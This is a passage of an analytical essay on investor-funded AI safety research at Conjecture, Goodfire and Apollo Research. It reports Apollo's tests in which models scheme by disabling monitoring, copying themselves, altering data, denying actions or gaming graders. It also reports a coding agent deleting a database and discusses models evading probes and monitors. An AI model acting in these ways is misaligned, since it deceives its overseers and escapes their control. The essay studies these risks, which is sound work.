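Commenters argued instead about what the investors expected. The sympathetic commenter had spoken to current and former staff, who said that Leahy had been direct with investors about wanting to reduce the risk of human extinction. The commenter added that people who invest their own money often have motives besides profit. This is plausible, since a rich individual, unlike a fund, has no outsiders to repay. The critics had heard from several sources that Conjecture pitched investors a much more product-focused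 company than it described to philanthropic funders, but they said they were not accusing Leahy of hiding his concern about extinction. Both accounts may be true, since investors could have known why Leahy wanted a company and still expected it to become a software business.

### The loss of FTX

Bankman-Fried was one of Conjecture's investors and also helped fund the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that gave some outside advisers, called regrantors, their own budgets for recommending grants. In August 2022 Conjecture discussed its plans in a private online channel with the fund's team and about 15 regrantors. FTX filed for bankruptcy that November, and the Future Fund collapsed with it.

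When an investor collapses, a company usually keeps the money it has already received for its shares, although bankruptcy administrators sometimes try to recover it. But the company can no longer expect further investment from that backer. Young companies count on their existing backers to join the following round, partly because new investors take it as a bad sign if they don't. In the same month, Conjecture lost a backer that might have joined its next round and a grantmaker whose funding it had been seeking.

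It is harder to say how much this changed. According to the critics, Conjecture tried to raise a Series B from investors sympathetic to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much AI safety work. With that money it would have become an alignment research organisation. The round largely failed, and the company turned to ordinary venture capital. The critics gave no date for the round, so it may have failed before FTX collapsed. They also blamed Conjecture's slower growth in 2023 mainly on a lack of money, without linking it to FTX.

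The critics reported that prominent effective altruist grantmakers had mostly turned Conjecture down or given it much less than it asked for, and they approved, because they thought the research weak and the company's governance poor. Conjecture's executives, who had criticised the same circle for supporting OpenAI and Anthropic, suspected that this disagreement over strategy was damaging their reputation. They also said that the private channel of August 2022 had shaped what most of the field's leaders in the San Francisco Bay Area thought of them. If that is right, a few dozen people largely decided whether Conjecture could get funding that did not depend on quick returns. A second large grantmaker would have helped, but the FTX Future Fund had filled that role for only a few months.

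### Why the research changed

There is little public evidence that investors forced Conjecture to make products. The critics wrote that the company "will be under pressure" to find a path to profitability, but that was a forecast. The founders said they held a majority of the votes and that venture investors owned about a third of the company. If so, the investors could not have ordered a change of research.

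The founders' opinions account for much of the shift away from interpretability. They had decided that their early work was weak, and they told critics that they were much more excited about cognitive emulation. Leahy later described a talk he had given at MIT arguing that interpretability would by default probably be dangerous on balance. He may not have held that view yet in November 2022, but if he did, he would have had reason to drop interpretability however much money the company had. Interpretability could also attract funding, since Goodfire later raised much larger rounds for it.

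Money is a better explanation for Verbalize. Transcribing speech does nothing for alignment, and a company with a secure Series B for research would have had little reason to build a consumer transcription service. So commercial pressure probably did reach the staff, but mainly through prospective investors. A laboratory that needs another round has to attract them, whatever its current shareholders would tolerate. The move to cognitive emulation fits both explanations, because the founders believed in it and businesses might have paid for parts of it.

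This was at least partly drift. In mid-2023 about two thirds of the staff were apparently still not working on products, but many of the interpretability researchers had left, and those who remained were sharing less with outsiders. The founders' attention was also moving to politics by then. In March 2023 Leahy signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Fox News' *Tech CEO warns AI risks 'human extinction'* quoted him on the letter that week, and also quoted Conjecture's description of its work as making AI systems "boundable, predictable and safe". *The Compendium*, which Leahy, Alfour and Shimi later wrote with two others, argues at length against racing to build superintelligence.

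Conjecture continued for some time after that. Leahy published a roadmap for "2025 and beyond" whose title refers to "cognitive provenance", which suggests that the company still wanted software whose reasoning people could trace. He later closed the company and went to work for a campaign to stop superintelligence. The critics had feared that Conjecture would instead struggle with its products and turn to training ever larger language models.

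He now seems to doubt that a startup is the right vehicle for the research. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Whistleblower Warns Superintelligence Could Overtake Human Control by 2027*, he believes that solving alignment could take decades of work by mathematicians, engineers, neuroscientists and philosophers, and he contrasts this with the industry's rapid product cycles. Few venture investors could wait that long.

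## Goodfire: interpretability research paid for by investors

By the end of 2022, Conjecture was moving away from interpretability. Less than two years later, investors began paying a new company, Goodfire, to work on it full time. By February 2026 they had invested $207M, more than six times what Elicit raised and about twenty times the critics' estimate of Conjecture's funding for 2022. If venture capital can sustain safety research that no customer pays for, it should be able to do so at Goodfire, which has plenty of money and does research close to something developers would buy.

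Goodfire is a public benefit corporation in San Francisco. Its chief executive, Eric Ho, previously founded a recruiting startup, where Dan Balsam, now Goodfire's chief technology officer, was the founding engineer. Tom McGrath, the chief scientist, came from DeepMind, where he started the team for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside a neural network.

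### Three funding rounds in eighteen months

The venture firm Lightspeed led Goodfire's first funding round, which raised $7M in August 2024. According to the announcement, *Goodfire raises $7M seed* (Deng, 2024), developers could not see inside their generative models, so when a model misbehaved they tried new prompts or paid for retraining. Goodfire planned to sell them tools to find and change the cause inside the model. It also hoped to reduce catastrophic risks. Nick Cammarata, an interpretability researcher who had left OpenAI, endorsed the company in the announcement, pointing to a "critical gap" between research and its practical use. He has since joined Goodfire.

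The gap Goodfire was founded to fill was partly commercial. A developer with a misbehaving model might well pay for a tool that showed why it misbehaved, if the tool worked, whereas nobody was going to pay Ought to find out whether factored cognition would keep a superhuman system honest.

Menlo Ventures led Goodfire's second round, which raised $50M in April 2025. Goodfire promised in *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* to spend the money on research and on its platform, Ember. Anthropic, which has its own interpretability team, also took part, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the field "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable. Anthropic put in $1M, or 2% of the round, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese news report from November 2026. It was Anthropic's first direct investment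 in another startup, so it probably helped Goodfire more as a recommendation than as money.

Goodfire raised $150M at a $1.25B valuation in its third round, which B Capital led in February 2026. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* lists Salesforce's venture fund and former Google CEO Eric Schmidt among the other investors, but not Anthropic. The company also committed in writing to research without an immediate use: "We fundamentally believe in basic research".

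| Date | Amount | What Goodfire planned to sell | What research it promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | $7M | Tools to inspect and edit a model's behaviour | A larger research team |
| April 2025 | $50M | Ember, a platform giving customers access to a model's internal parts | Studies of image, reasoning and scientific models |
| February 2026 | $150M | A "model design environment", with monitoring, and help with scientific discovery | Basic research on how networks work |

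Goodfire's last round was about 21 times the size of its first, and its promise to do research became more explicit as it raised more. The main addition was scientific work, in which Goodfire uses interpretability to learn from models that outperform people at some narrow task. It worked with Prima Mente, which had built a model of the epigenome (the chemical marks on DNA that help control which genes are active), and reported finding a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease in that model. This work is some way from alignment, but the same researchers do it with the same methods, and a hospital that wants to know what a medical model has learned gives Goodfire another reason to improve those methods. By the definition used here, this is expansion, and it would become drift only if Goodfire's work on understanding language models shrank to make room for it.

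### What customers buy

Ember customers could steer a model by turning the internal signal for a concept up or down while the model was running. The company later described its platform as an environment for designing models, which its own staff use for research and its customers use alongside them. In February 2026 it named Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute, a biology research institute, as partners. For Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, it built small detectors called probes that catch personal information by reading a model's internal activity. Mawby and Landes had this kind of monitoring tool in mind.

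Goodfire's contracts with large customers run to seven figures, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, a 2026 episode on which Balsam appeared. The episode marked the launch of Silico, an AI agent that runs interpretability and machine-learning experiments. Goodfire built it for its own researchers, noticed they were working faster, and decided to sell it for $1,000 a month. The subscription covers five to ten experiments a week, a number Goodfire hopes to double within a couple of months. Balsam said the company was not making significant money on individual subscriptions. Goodfire also subsidizes the field on a small scale by offering grants to life-science and AI safety researchers.

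Many of the early uses have little to do with safety. Baseten is using Silico to make models cheaper to run, and Prime Intellect is using it to automate the last stages of training. Another user edited a model's weights directly to rescue a training run that had collapsed. A one-day hackathon inside Goodfire produced classifiers for biological risk and guardrails against cyberattacks, but also models that performed just as well with half their parameters removed. A tool that shows why a model fails also makes models easier to improve, and customers will pay for the improvement whether or not they care about alignment.

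McGrath and Balsam have both denied that Goodfire is trying to build AI that improves itself. Balsam also said he would ideally like the industry to build perhaps one more generation of models and then pause for a while. There is no reason to doubt him, but a company that sells an automated research agent speeds up AI development to some extent, whatever its founders prefer. Silico runs only on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so Goodfire depends on two of the companies whose systems it wants to make understandable.

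### What the valuation requires

Investors bought into Goodfire at a $1.25B valuation in February 2026. For them to make ten times their money, the company would have to be worth $12.5B. If a buyer would pay ten times yearly revenue, Goodfire would need revenue of $1.25B a year. That would take 625 enterprise customers paying $2M a year each, or about 104,000 Silico subscriptions at $12,000 a year.

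The number of customers needed depends on these multiples, which are all assumptions. At 30 times revenue, a price investors sometimes accept for a fast-growing company, about 208 enterprise customers would be enough. If Goodfire sells another fifth of the company to new investors along the way, the February investors would need it to be worth about $15.6B, because their share would be smaller.

Paying for the research itself would take far fewer customers than the 625 or so that investors are hoping for. Suppose 30 people at Goodfire do work that no customer pays for, at the $250,000 a year each used in earlier examples. They would cost $7.5M a year, before computing costs. If half of every $2M contract is profit, eight contracts could sustain the group indefinitely.

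Between these two numbers, Goodfire could fund its research but would disappoint its investors. With 40 such customers, it would take in $80M a year and could easily afford its researchers. At ten times revenue, it would be worth $800M, less than it was worth in February 2026. Its investors would have lost money on paper and would press for faster growth just when the research had become self-supporting.

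Goodfire is probably years away from having to choose. A staff of 100 at the same rate would cost $25M a year, so the $150M would last six years if computing were free. Computing is a major expense for a company that studies models with a trillion parameters, but the reserve is still large. The third round was less than a year ago, which is too recent for drift to show.

### Research with no evident buyer

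By a rough count, half of the Goodfire studies listed alongside Balsam's interview have no obvious buyer. They include work on why larger models retain rare skills, how a model does arithmetic internally, and the shapes in which networks store concepts. Most of the company's recent output is on the last topic, which it calls neural geometry.

Balsam thinks the picture that sparse autoencoders rely on, which was the standard one, is too simple. In that picture, a model represents each concept as a separate direction, and a longer arrow means more of the concept. But models seem to store the days of the week on a circle, which makes sense because the week repeats. This explains a problem with steering. The obvious way to change Monday into Friday is to push the model along a straight line from one to the other. If the seven days are evenly spaced, the midpoint of that line is only about a fifth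 of the way from the circle's centre to its edge. No day is stored there, so the model is in a state that does not occur in normal use. Moving around the edge of the circle avoids this.

No customer commissioned Goodfire's study of how models represent days of the week, but the result helps explain a fault in its product. Users of the Ember demonstration had found that weak steering did nothing and strong steering produced gibberish. Balsam now thinks the cause was steering in a straight line instead of along the curve of the model's representations. Following the curve also let Goodfire control harder properties, such as the number of blades in a propeller-shaped protein. This case fits Nelson's later view that basic research often begins with a puzzle about why some technology behaves as it does.

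Balsam compares a model to an old body of software code in which some parts interact when they should not. He says researchers have become good at reading the code, but rewriting it is an open problem. In one case, models were told that the least drunk of several friends had had four drinks, and they advised that friend to drive everyone home. A Goodfire researcher traced the advice to a single neuron that tracked the number of drinks but responded too weakly. Strengthening its response corrected the answer. Balsam calls this kind of steering "cheating". It demonstrates the cause, but a general repair would be a model in which the neuron had worked properly from the start.

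### Cammarata's claim that networks are readable

Goodfire's most widely discussed research that no customer paid for is Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026. In it, Cammarata argued that the field had misunderstood why neurons look so confusing, and that he had helped spread the misunderstanding.

Some neurons respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, the theory that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neuron because they seldom occur together. If so, knowing what a neuron responds to reveals little, and researchers must first untangle the network with a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder. Much of the field, including Conjecture's early team, worked on untangling networks.

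The most famous example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model, that responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Cammarata looked at the pictures again and saw a V shape in all of them. The neuron also responds to foxes' faces and V-shaped flames, and rounded shapes lower its activation. He also retrained InceptionV1 on the same data and at the same size, with ordinary improvements to its design. In the new version, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

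He thinks most of the remaining confusion comes from what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron develops new uses from old ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then the word "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A researcher who saw only the first and last uses would call them unrelated.

The figures that drew most attention came from language models.

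| Model and date | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | Neurons that were interpretable on the project's most generous measure | 1.7% of 307,200 |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Neurons with one main meaning | About 70% of a random sample of 500 |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Neuron "poles" with one main job, allowing small related offshoots | About 90% |

A pole is the strongly positive or strongly negative end of a neuron's range, and the two ends can mean different things. The jump from 1.7% to 90% therefore compares different models, units, definitions of success and tools. Zvi Mowshowitz makes the same complaint in *I Can See Everything*, though he calls the work a solid contribution. The two GPT-2 XL figures reported by Hindustan Times make a better comparison because the model is the same. With 500 neurons, the sampling error is only about four percentage points, so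 chance cannot explain the rise. But it is unclear how much of the rise comes from better tools and how much from a looser standard.

Cammarata concedes much of this. He writes that the share depends on how weak a signal the researcher tries to explain and on what counts as one thing, and that he included a figure because early readers felt lost without one. He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

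Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thought several of the example neurons still seemed to have more than one meaning. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, he found the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". His main worry is that people may understand most of what a neuron does and still miss the part that matters. For example, a neuron for pointed objects could help carry out a dangerous plan when it fires together with another neuron.

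Other specialists were even less enthusiastic. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies alignment theory, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Some OpenAI staff, however, spoke of a major moment in scientific history. Mowshowitz quotes an observer who noticed that the loudest praise came from OpenAI employees outside interpretability, while interpretability researchers mostly thought the essay was fine.

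Goodfire followed the essay with measurements in November. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) reports three kinds of test on a newer model in the Qwen family.

1. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass through the model. Its prediction error rose by only 2.9%, so most of what the model uses is in the strong signals.
2. They traced what feeds each neuron and what uses its output, then grouped the results into distinct roles. Most neurons had a single role, or one that mattered far more than the rest.
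3. They had AI agents write a short description of each neuron and tested whether another model could use it. Given only the description, the second model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When the researchers removed a neuron and replaced it with a simulation from its description, they recovered 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired.

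This is much stronger evidence than the essay's percentages, because a description has to predict something. The 95% figure is the least impressive, since random text is easier to rule out than text on a neighbouring subject. The 73% figure leaves a substantial remainder, to which Nanda's worry applies. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings, a more modest position than the title of Cammarata's essay suggests.

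Any laboratory can now use these findings without paying Goodfire. If the findings hold up, they also reduce the need for the complex untangling tools that Goodfire and its rivals have spent years building. A company guided only by its product plans would have had little reason to publish the findings.

### Using interpretability to guide training

The dispute over intentional design is about both safety and business. McGrath proposed the idea in Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, published on the day of the third funding round. Developers today train a model, test it, adjust the data and try again. He wants them to see what the model would learn from each training example and choose which parts to keep.

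McGrath gives the example of training a model on mathematics problems solved by someone talking like a pirate. The model gets better at mathematics but also starts talking like a pirate. Interpretability tools can split the proposed change to the model into labelled parts, so that a developer can keep the mathematics and reject the pirate talk. Just deleting the pirate part doesn't work, because the model learns to talk that way by another route. McGrath says some algorithms get around this, but so far they can shape only fairly simple behaviours.

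Goodfire's main practical result is on hallucinations, the false statements that language models make with confidence. The method works roughly like this:

1. Make a copy of the model and freeze it, so that its weights never change.
2. Train a probe on the frozen copy's internal activity to recognise statements that are probably false.
3. Let the original model write answers.
4. Run each answer through the frozen copy and let the probe score it.
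5. Reward the original model for answers with fewer flagged statements, adjust its weights, and repeat.

If the model writes that a bridge opened in 1932 and the frozen copy's activity suggests that the date is a guess, the reward falls. The model can raise the reward by giving a date it has learned or by writing that it doesn't know. Goodfire reports that this kind of training cut hallucinations by half in one language model.

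Many safety researchers object that a model trained against a detector can learn to evade it while keeping the bad behaviour, so its makers can no longer trust the detector. McGrath agrees that simple versions of the method fail this way, but says the frozen copy has prevented it so far. The model being trained cannot rearrange the internal activity that the probe reads, because that activity belongs to the copy. The result held up over billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), and the probe could still spot hallucinations in the trained model, which surprised him.

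This answers only a narrow version of the objection. The model can still learn to write text that misleads the frozen copy. False dates and invented citations are also easier targets than deliberate deception, where a capable model might have its own reasons to evade the probe. Balsam, who is more guarded than McGrath, calls the area badly understudied, with mixed results, and suspects that a probe might survive some kinds of training but fail under long reinforcement learning. He still rejects a general ban because he sees no way to achieve alignment without intervening in training, but he would rule out rewarding a group of cooperating agents together.

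A second objection is that training a model with interpretability tools makes them less useful to everyone else as a test. Amodei has proposed using interpretability as a final test for models, which would lose much of its value if the developer had already used it in training. McGrath suggests training with one set of tools and testing with another. The training tools would have to use little compute, while the testing tools could be slow and thorough because developers need them only once, before release. He concedes that today's most successful tools share a basic assumption, so a model that defeats one may defeat the others. He writes that all such solutions are hypothetical and would need extensive testing before anyone let them "anywhere near a frontier training run".

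A customer that halves its model's false statements by training with interpretability tools gets the whole benefit and will pay for it. If this kind of training gradually weakens interpretability as an independent check, the loss falls on everyone who relies on that check, and Goodfire is not charged for it. No customer therefore pays for the research that would settle whether testing tools stay reliable after years of training with related ones. McGrath has promised to invest in that research.

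### OpenAI's offer and the publishing policy

In the summer of 2026, while OpenAI was trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches, Sam Altman and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* disclosed the talks in November. A price above $5B would have been more than four times Goodfire's February valuation. According to IT之家's summary, Goodfire's managers thought the company could be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold to several AI developers.

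At ten times revenue, $5B would imply sales of $500M a year, or 250 contracts of $2M. A company barely two years old is unlikely to have had sales close to that, so OpenAI was presumably willing to pay for the researchers and for what they might find. Altman took a particular interest in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. This fits Rosenberg's account of why firms do basic research, except that here the research impressed a possible owner. An acquisition would also have rewarded venture investors for research no customer buys.

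The research might continue after such a sale, but the new owner would decide which problems to study and how much to publish. Goodfire kept those decisions by refusing the offer, although its managers reportedly cited value as the reason. In November, the press still compared the offer with the $1.25B valuation from the February round, so that round appears to be the company's latest.

The two companies did make a smaller agreement. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside groups that would work inside the company. Goodfire's researchers will study models during training, look for undesired behaviour and help to fix it. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) called Goodfire's terms the vaguest of the four and said nobody had explained what "deep access" to OpenAI's systems meant.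 According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The arrangement looks more like the help Goodfire gives its large customers than like an audit.

Still, Goodfire's staff will now see a leading developer's models while they are still in training, whereas most interpretability researchers outside the largest laboratories have to study models whose weights are public. This will let Goodfire study how the meaning of a model's parts changes during training. McGrath wrote in February that understanding these changes was perhaps the hardest problem ahead, because interpretability tools otherwise go out of date as the model learns.

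Balsam told the podcast that Goodfire had "published nearly all of our research". Outsiders cannot check how much it has left unpublished, but the public record gives his claim considerable support. The study on hallucinations came out six days after McGrath promised it in his essay, the company posted three more studies in the first half of June 2026, and the November paper on neurons came with a public atlas for browsing them. Conjecture, by comparison, had shared less and less with outsiders as its plans became more commercial.

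Goodfire will probably keep two kinds of knowledge private. One is its researchers' working skill, which they have written into Silico's instructions and which Balsam presents as one of the main reasons to buy Silico. The other is what they learn inside OpenAI. Goodfire intends to publish some of those findings as the work goes on, but findings about an unreleased model also concern a client's product. McGrath's wording in February was more cautious than Balsam's. He expected to release "substantial amounts" of the work on new interpretability methods, which would allow the company to withhold some of it.

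## Apollo Research: a non-profit evaluator that became a company

Apollo Research is another of the four groups that OpenAI chose in November 2026 to work inside the company. It announced itself in May 2023 as a non-profit project, supported by philanthropic foundations, and became a public benefit corporation in January 2026. On the same day, its chief executive and co-founder, Marius Hobbhahn, published his reasons for selling safety products and a list of ways the plan could go wrong. Apollo's later actions can therefore be compared with his warnings.

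Apollo was founded to study scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims that its developers and users never gave it. A typical test gives a model a goal and some tools, then lets it discover that the people in charge want something else. Testers watch whether it turns off its monitoring, copies itself elsewhere, alters data, or later denies what it did. In December 2024 Apollo tested six leading models and found that several could scheme when strongly nudged to pursue a goal, according to *Scheming research*, its catalogue of studies. Because of the nudging, the results are much stronger evidence that the models could scheme than that they would in ordinary use. The following year Apollo and OpenAI studied a training method that made such behaviour much rarer but did not eliminate it. Models had also become better at recognising tests, so some of the improvement may have occurred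 only because they recognised that they were being tested.

In 2023 it was hard to see who would buy this research. By 2026 the developers themselves wanted it.

### Leaving the fiscal sponsor

Until January 2026 Apollo operated under a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives donations and handles legal matters for a project. Apollo Research (2026) explained its change to a company mainly by demand, saying that the market for its research and evaluations was growing quickly and that a non-profit would struggle to serve it at scale. It also thought that safety tools lagged far behind the risks, that a company could grow faster, and that AI safety would become a large market, which Apollo wanted to help shape. Donors had mostly turned Conjecture away, but Apollo did not say that this had happened to it.

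Fifty Years (50Y) led the seed round, as it had led Elicit's. Other backers included Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures and the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson, and investors offered more than Apollo was raising. The money was for a new product team, separate from the researchers. Apollo also promised to expand its research, and said that philanthropy would continue to fund some of its governance work and research. This arrangement is more cautious than Conjecture's, because the work least likely to find a customer does not depend entirely on investors.

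The new company bought intellectual property from the non-profit, much as Elicit had bought Ought's. Too low a price would have given private shareholders part of the value of work that donors had funded. Apollo hired an outside firm to value the property and paid the assessed amount. Apollo had not decided what the non-profit would do next, but said that any remaining money would go to the non-profit's original mission, perhaps to the science of scheming or to policy on loss of control, where people can no longer direct or stop an AI system.

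The announcement leaves out the price of the intellectual property, the size of the seed round and the valuation. The valuation matters most for the future of the research, because without it outsiders can't tell how large the product business must become to satisfy investors. Apollo also didn't say how much AI companies pay for its evaluations, so outsiders can't work out how much research the existing business could support.

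### The mission seats

Apollo reserves the third and sixth seats on its board of directors as "mission seats". The board had three seats in January 2026, so the sixth will exist only if the board grows to that size. Mission directors must be independent of both the company and its funders. Their mandate allows them to put the mission ahead of other considerations, which for an ordinary director would normally include shareholders' returns. The first mission director is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his forecasts of AI progress.

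Kokotajlo holds one of three votes on the present board, so he can decide a question only when the other two directors disagree. If the board grows to five before the sixth seat exists, his share will fall to a fifth. On a board of six, the two mission directors would together hold a third of the votes, the same share he has now. They would need one ally to force a tie and two to win.

A special power, such as a veto over the sale of the company, could make up for the mission directors' lack of votes, but Apollo has not announced one. It has also not said who appoints these directors, who can remove them, or how long they serve. An independent director whom shareholders can replace at any time has little protection in a serious dispute, whatever the mandate. Apollo said it was working on further safeguards, but whether courts would enforce such promises is a separate question. A mission director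 can at least resign publicly, which a company whose business depends on trust would want to avoid.

### Hobbhahn's argument

Hobbhahn (2026) wrote *The case for AGI safety products* for himself rather than for Apollo. He uses "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for systems that could automate AI safety research, for example by competently running a project that would take a human expert six months or more. He thinks his argument is less clear for systems far beyond that level. His argument is roughly as follows.

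1. Whether a company should sell safety products depends on how close customers' wishes are to what would reduce extreme risks. If they are close, customers provide quick and useful feedback. If they aren't, selling products is worse than not selling them, because customers draw the company away from the important work.
2. AGI will probably be a larger version of today's systems, made of the same kind of network and trained with far more reinforcement learning (training by reward) on long tasks. He expects breakthroughs in memory and in learning after release, but not a fundamentally different kind of system. Much of what people learn by making today's systems safer should therefore apply to AGI.
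3. Some problems that customers have now overlap with the problems of AGI. A company that solves one of them for many buyers can learn much faster than a laboratory studying a few rare cases.
4. As AI takes over more of the economy, the people overseeing it will need tools to keep it under control. IT security is about 5 to 10% of the IT market, and AI safety might reach a similar share, although Hobbhahn can also imagine much smaller or larger figures.
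5. Safety research that AI systems carry out will need a lot of computing power. He guessed that an organisation could usefully spend $10M to $100M on it in 2026 or 2027, and that venture investors would usually move faster than philanthropists.
6. Companies interested only in profit would enter the market too late, because some catastrophes have to be prevented before anyone has seen one.

Since he wrote, Coefficient Giving has begun to offer grants of more than $100M. A safety group that needs $50M of computing power therefore has a better chance of raising it without investors, but it must persuade one of a few grantmakers.

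Most of the argument depends on the claim that lessons transfer, which Hobbhahn calls "load-bearing". He says readers who doubt it, including those who think AGI safety depends mostly on theoretical progress, should reject the whole case.

A bank might buy software that monitors its coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code on their own, and raises an alarm if one copies a password into a public file. To build that monitor, the vendor had to learn how to search very long records of an agent's actions, rate the severity of each problem, and keep false alarms rare enough that staff leave it on. An AI developer would need the same skills to find out whether a much more capable system was sabotaging its own safety tests. Hobbhahn thinks this overlap is common where the main thing lacking is a good method, because a method that works can be applied to many kinds of failure.

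But the agent in this example did not hide its mistake, whereas a scheming agent would try to make sabotage look like an ordinary bug. If the bank's records contain thousands of careless errors but no deliberate deception, the vendor could keep improving its product without learning whether it would catch a schemer. Transfer to scheming is more plausible for access controls, another of Hobbhahn's examples. If an agent has no permission to read the salary database, its motives matter much less, although a very capable agent might still find a way in.

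Hobbhahn's best evidence is that the two kinds of problem have been getting closer. Since late 2024, researchers have seen "baby versions" of failures that theorists had predicted, including the scheming in Apollo's tests. Ordinary users have also encountered some of these failures. For example, a coding agent on Replit deleted a database. He named monitoring as the most obvious candidate for a safety product but conceded that nobody had yet verified the idea in practice.

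### Exceptions and warnings

Hobbhahn excludes a lot of safety research from his argument. He thinks companies should leave nearly all theoretical work, such as research on the mathematics of goal-directed agents, to others. He also thinks two organisations known for theory, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Alignment Research Center, should probably not seek profits, because their work has no obvious business case and market feedback would push them to change subject. He considers governance research too hard to turn into products, though consultants might make a living from advising companies and governments. Some other useful work could pay for itself on a small scale but would never grow enough for investors. He suggests that it belongs in a non-profit, a small consultancy, or a loss-making part of a larger organisation.

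He therefore proposed that funders pay for a six-month trial before researchers choose a legal form. Apollo kept its governance team inside the company. This arrangement fits the option of a loss-making division and explains why the team still needs donors.

Even where a product makes sense, its makers may be "pulled sideways", and he describes how this could happen to a company like his:

- A company sells safety evaluations to AI laboratories. The laboratories also want tests of what their models can do, and environments in which to train them, and these are more profitable.
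- A company builds safety monitors, then finds that customers will pay more to use them for analysing a model's abilities.
- A company makes tools for the laboratories, which turn out to be too small a market. It moves to ordinary business customers, with no clear reason to think that the new work will help with AGI.

Someone inside the company could defend each of these moves by arguing that selling training environments would increase the safety budget, and that monitoring for ordinary faults would teach staff to build better monitors. Hobbhahn calls this motivated reasoning and says he worries about it personally. Such arguments are sometimes correct, which makes the bad ones hard to recognise. His warning is also a reason to give less weight to a founder's reassurances, so what Apollo has published and sold is better evidence.

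### Readers' objections

One reader thought Hobbhahn was worrying too early. The reader argued that successful startups usually change direction at least once, and that a company with plenty of money and staff can return to safety later with a second product, while founders who insist on helping with AGI from the first day may never find customers. The cases of Conjecture and Elicit make that second product look less certain. Conjecture was never able to afford one, and Elicit, which has many customers, still has to choose projects with good revenue potential.

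Another reader, who was also thinking of building safety monitors, suspected that the name was flattering, because a monitor that makes AI more reliable for business also makes it easier to sell. A developer that cared about safety only for profit might build the same thing. The reader did see one large benefit, which was that monitors in real use could turn up many reproducible examples of misaligned behaviour. Safety researchers badly need such examples, but the vendor would have to share them without exposing customers' private code.

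Hobbhahn agreed that good monitors would probably make AI more useful to businesses, since doubts about safety hold back some uses. But he thought they were unlikely to advance the most capable models, on which hundreds of people already work full-time, and he judged the risk low and the benefits high. The reader replied that those people are not all working on monitors, and that the main worry was that making AI easier to sell makes developing new models more profitable. Hobbhahn addressed whether a monitor makes a model more capable, but not whether the extra sales pay for the next model. The effect is surely tiny for a small company, but it would grow with Apollo's success.

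A third commenter asked why Apollo had become a public benefit corporation, when an ordinary company can also put its mission first and may find it slightly easier to raise money. Someone from Fulcrum Research, another safety startup, replied that no investor in Fulcrum's seed round had cared about the distinction.

### Apollo's research in 2026

Apollo's *Scheming research* and its monitoring page, *From Research to Product*, give dates for most of what it released in the year it became a company.

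| 2026 | Scheming and evaluation | Monitoring and product |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | Evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Thinking; no formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 | Product plan; first version of Watcher, a monitor for coding agents |
| April to June | Evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark; new research agenda | Research agenda for monitoring |
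| July to September | Evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol; paper on reward-seeking; case for embedded evaluation | Comparison of 16 models as monitors; tests of Anthropic's monitor; study of monitoring instructions |
| October and November | Plan for embedded evaluations of scheming; pilot inside OpenAI | Report on tests of OpenAI's monitor |

Apollo evaluated five models between January and early July, compared with eight in all of 2025. It also declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, which is some evidence that it does not give a verdict whenever a developer wants one. The July paper was the kind of research that customers seldom order. Visible misbehaviour had been falling in the newest models, and Apollo asked whether they were becoming aligned or just learning what their graders reward. The paper found that the kind of reinforcement learning used in real products makes models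 more inclined to seek reward.

More surprisingly, Apollo made evaluations its second priority in *Apollo Update May 2026*, even though it had reported rising demand for them. Its first priority was a "Science of Scheming", research on whether future models will have misaligned preferences by default and whether training against those preferences will fail. By the definition used here, this isn't drift, because it is a new approach to the founding gap. If anything, it took Apollo away from the work that was easiest to sell. But ten months and one seed round are not much of a test, because Apollo had fresh money and the pressure described earlier usually comes when a company has to raise more.

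The May update also makes an argument that is in tension with Hobbhahn's premise. Apollo wrote that evaluations of today's models cannot reveal what the next generation will do, which is why it wanted to study trends across generations. A monitor developed with today's customers has a similar weakness, because its makers have tuned it on the failures of today's agents. The two positions are compatible if tools stay useful longer than findings do, since software for reading an agent's records might still work when statistics about last year's agents are out of date. But Apollo also expects models' written reasoning to become harder to read and less faithful, and a monitor relies on that kind of evidence. Hobbhahn had partly anticipated this, arguing that an agent's interactions with other software, such as the code it writes, would probably stay readable for longer than its reasoning.

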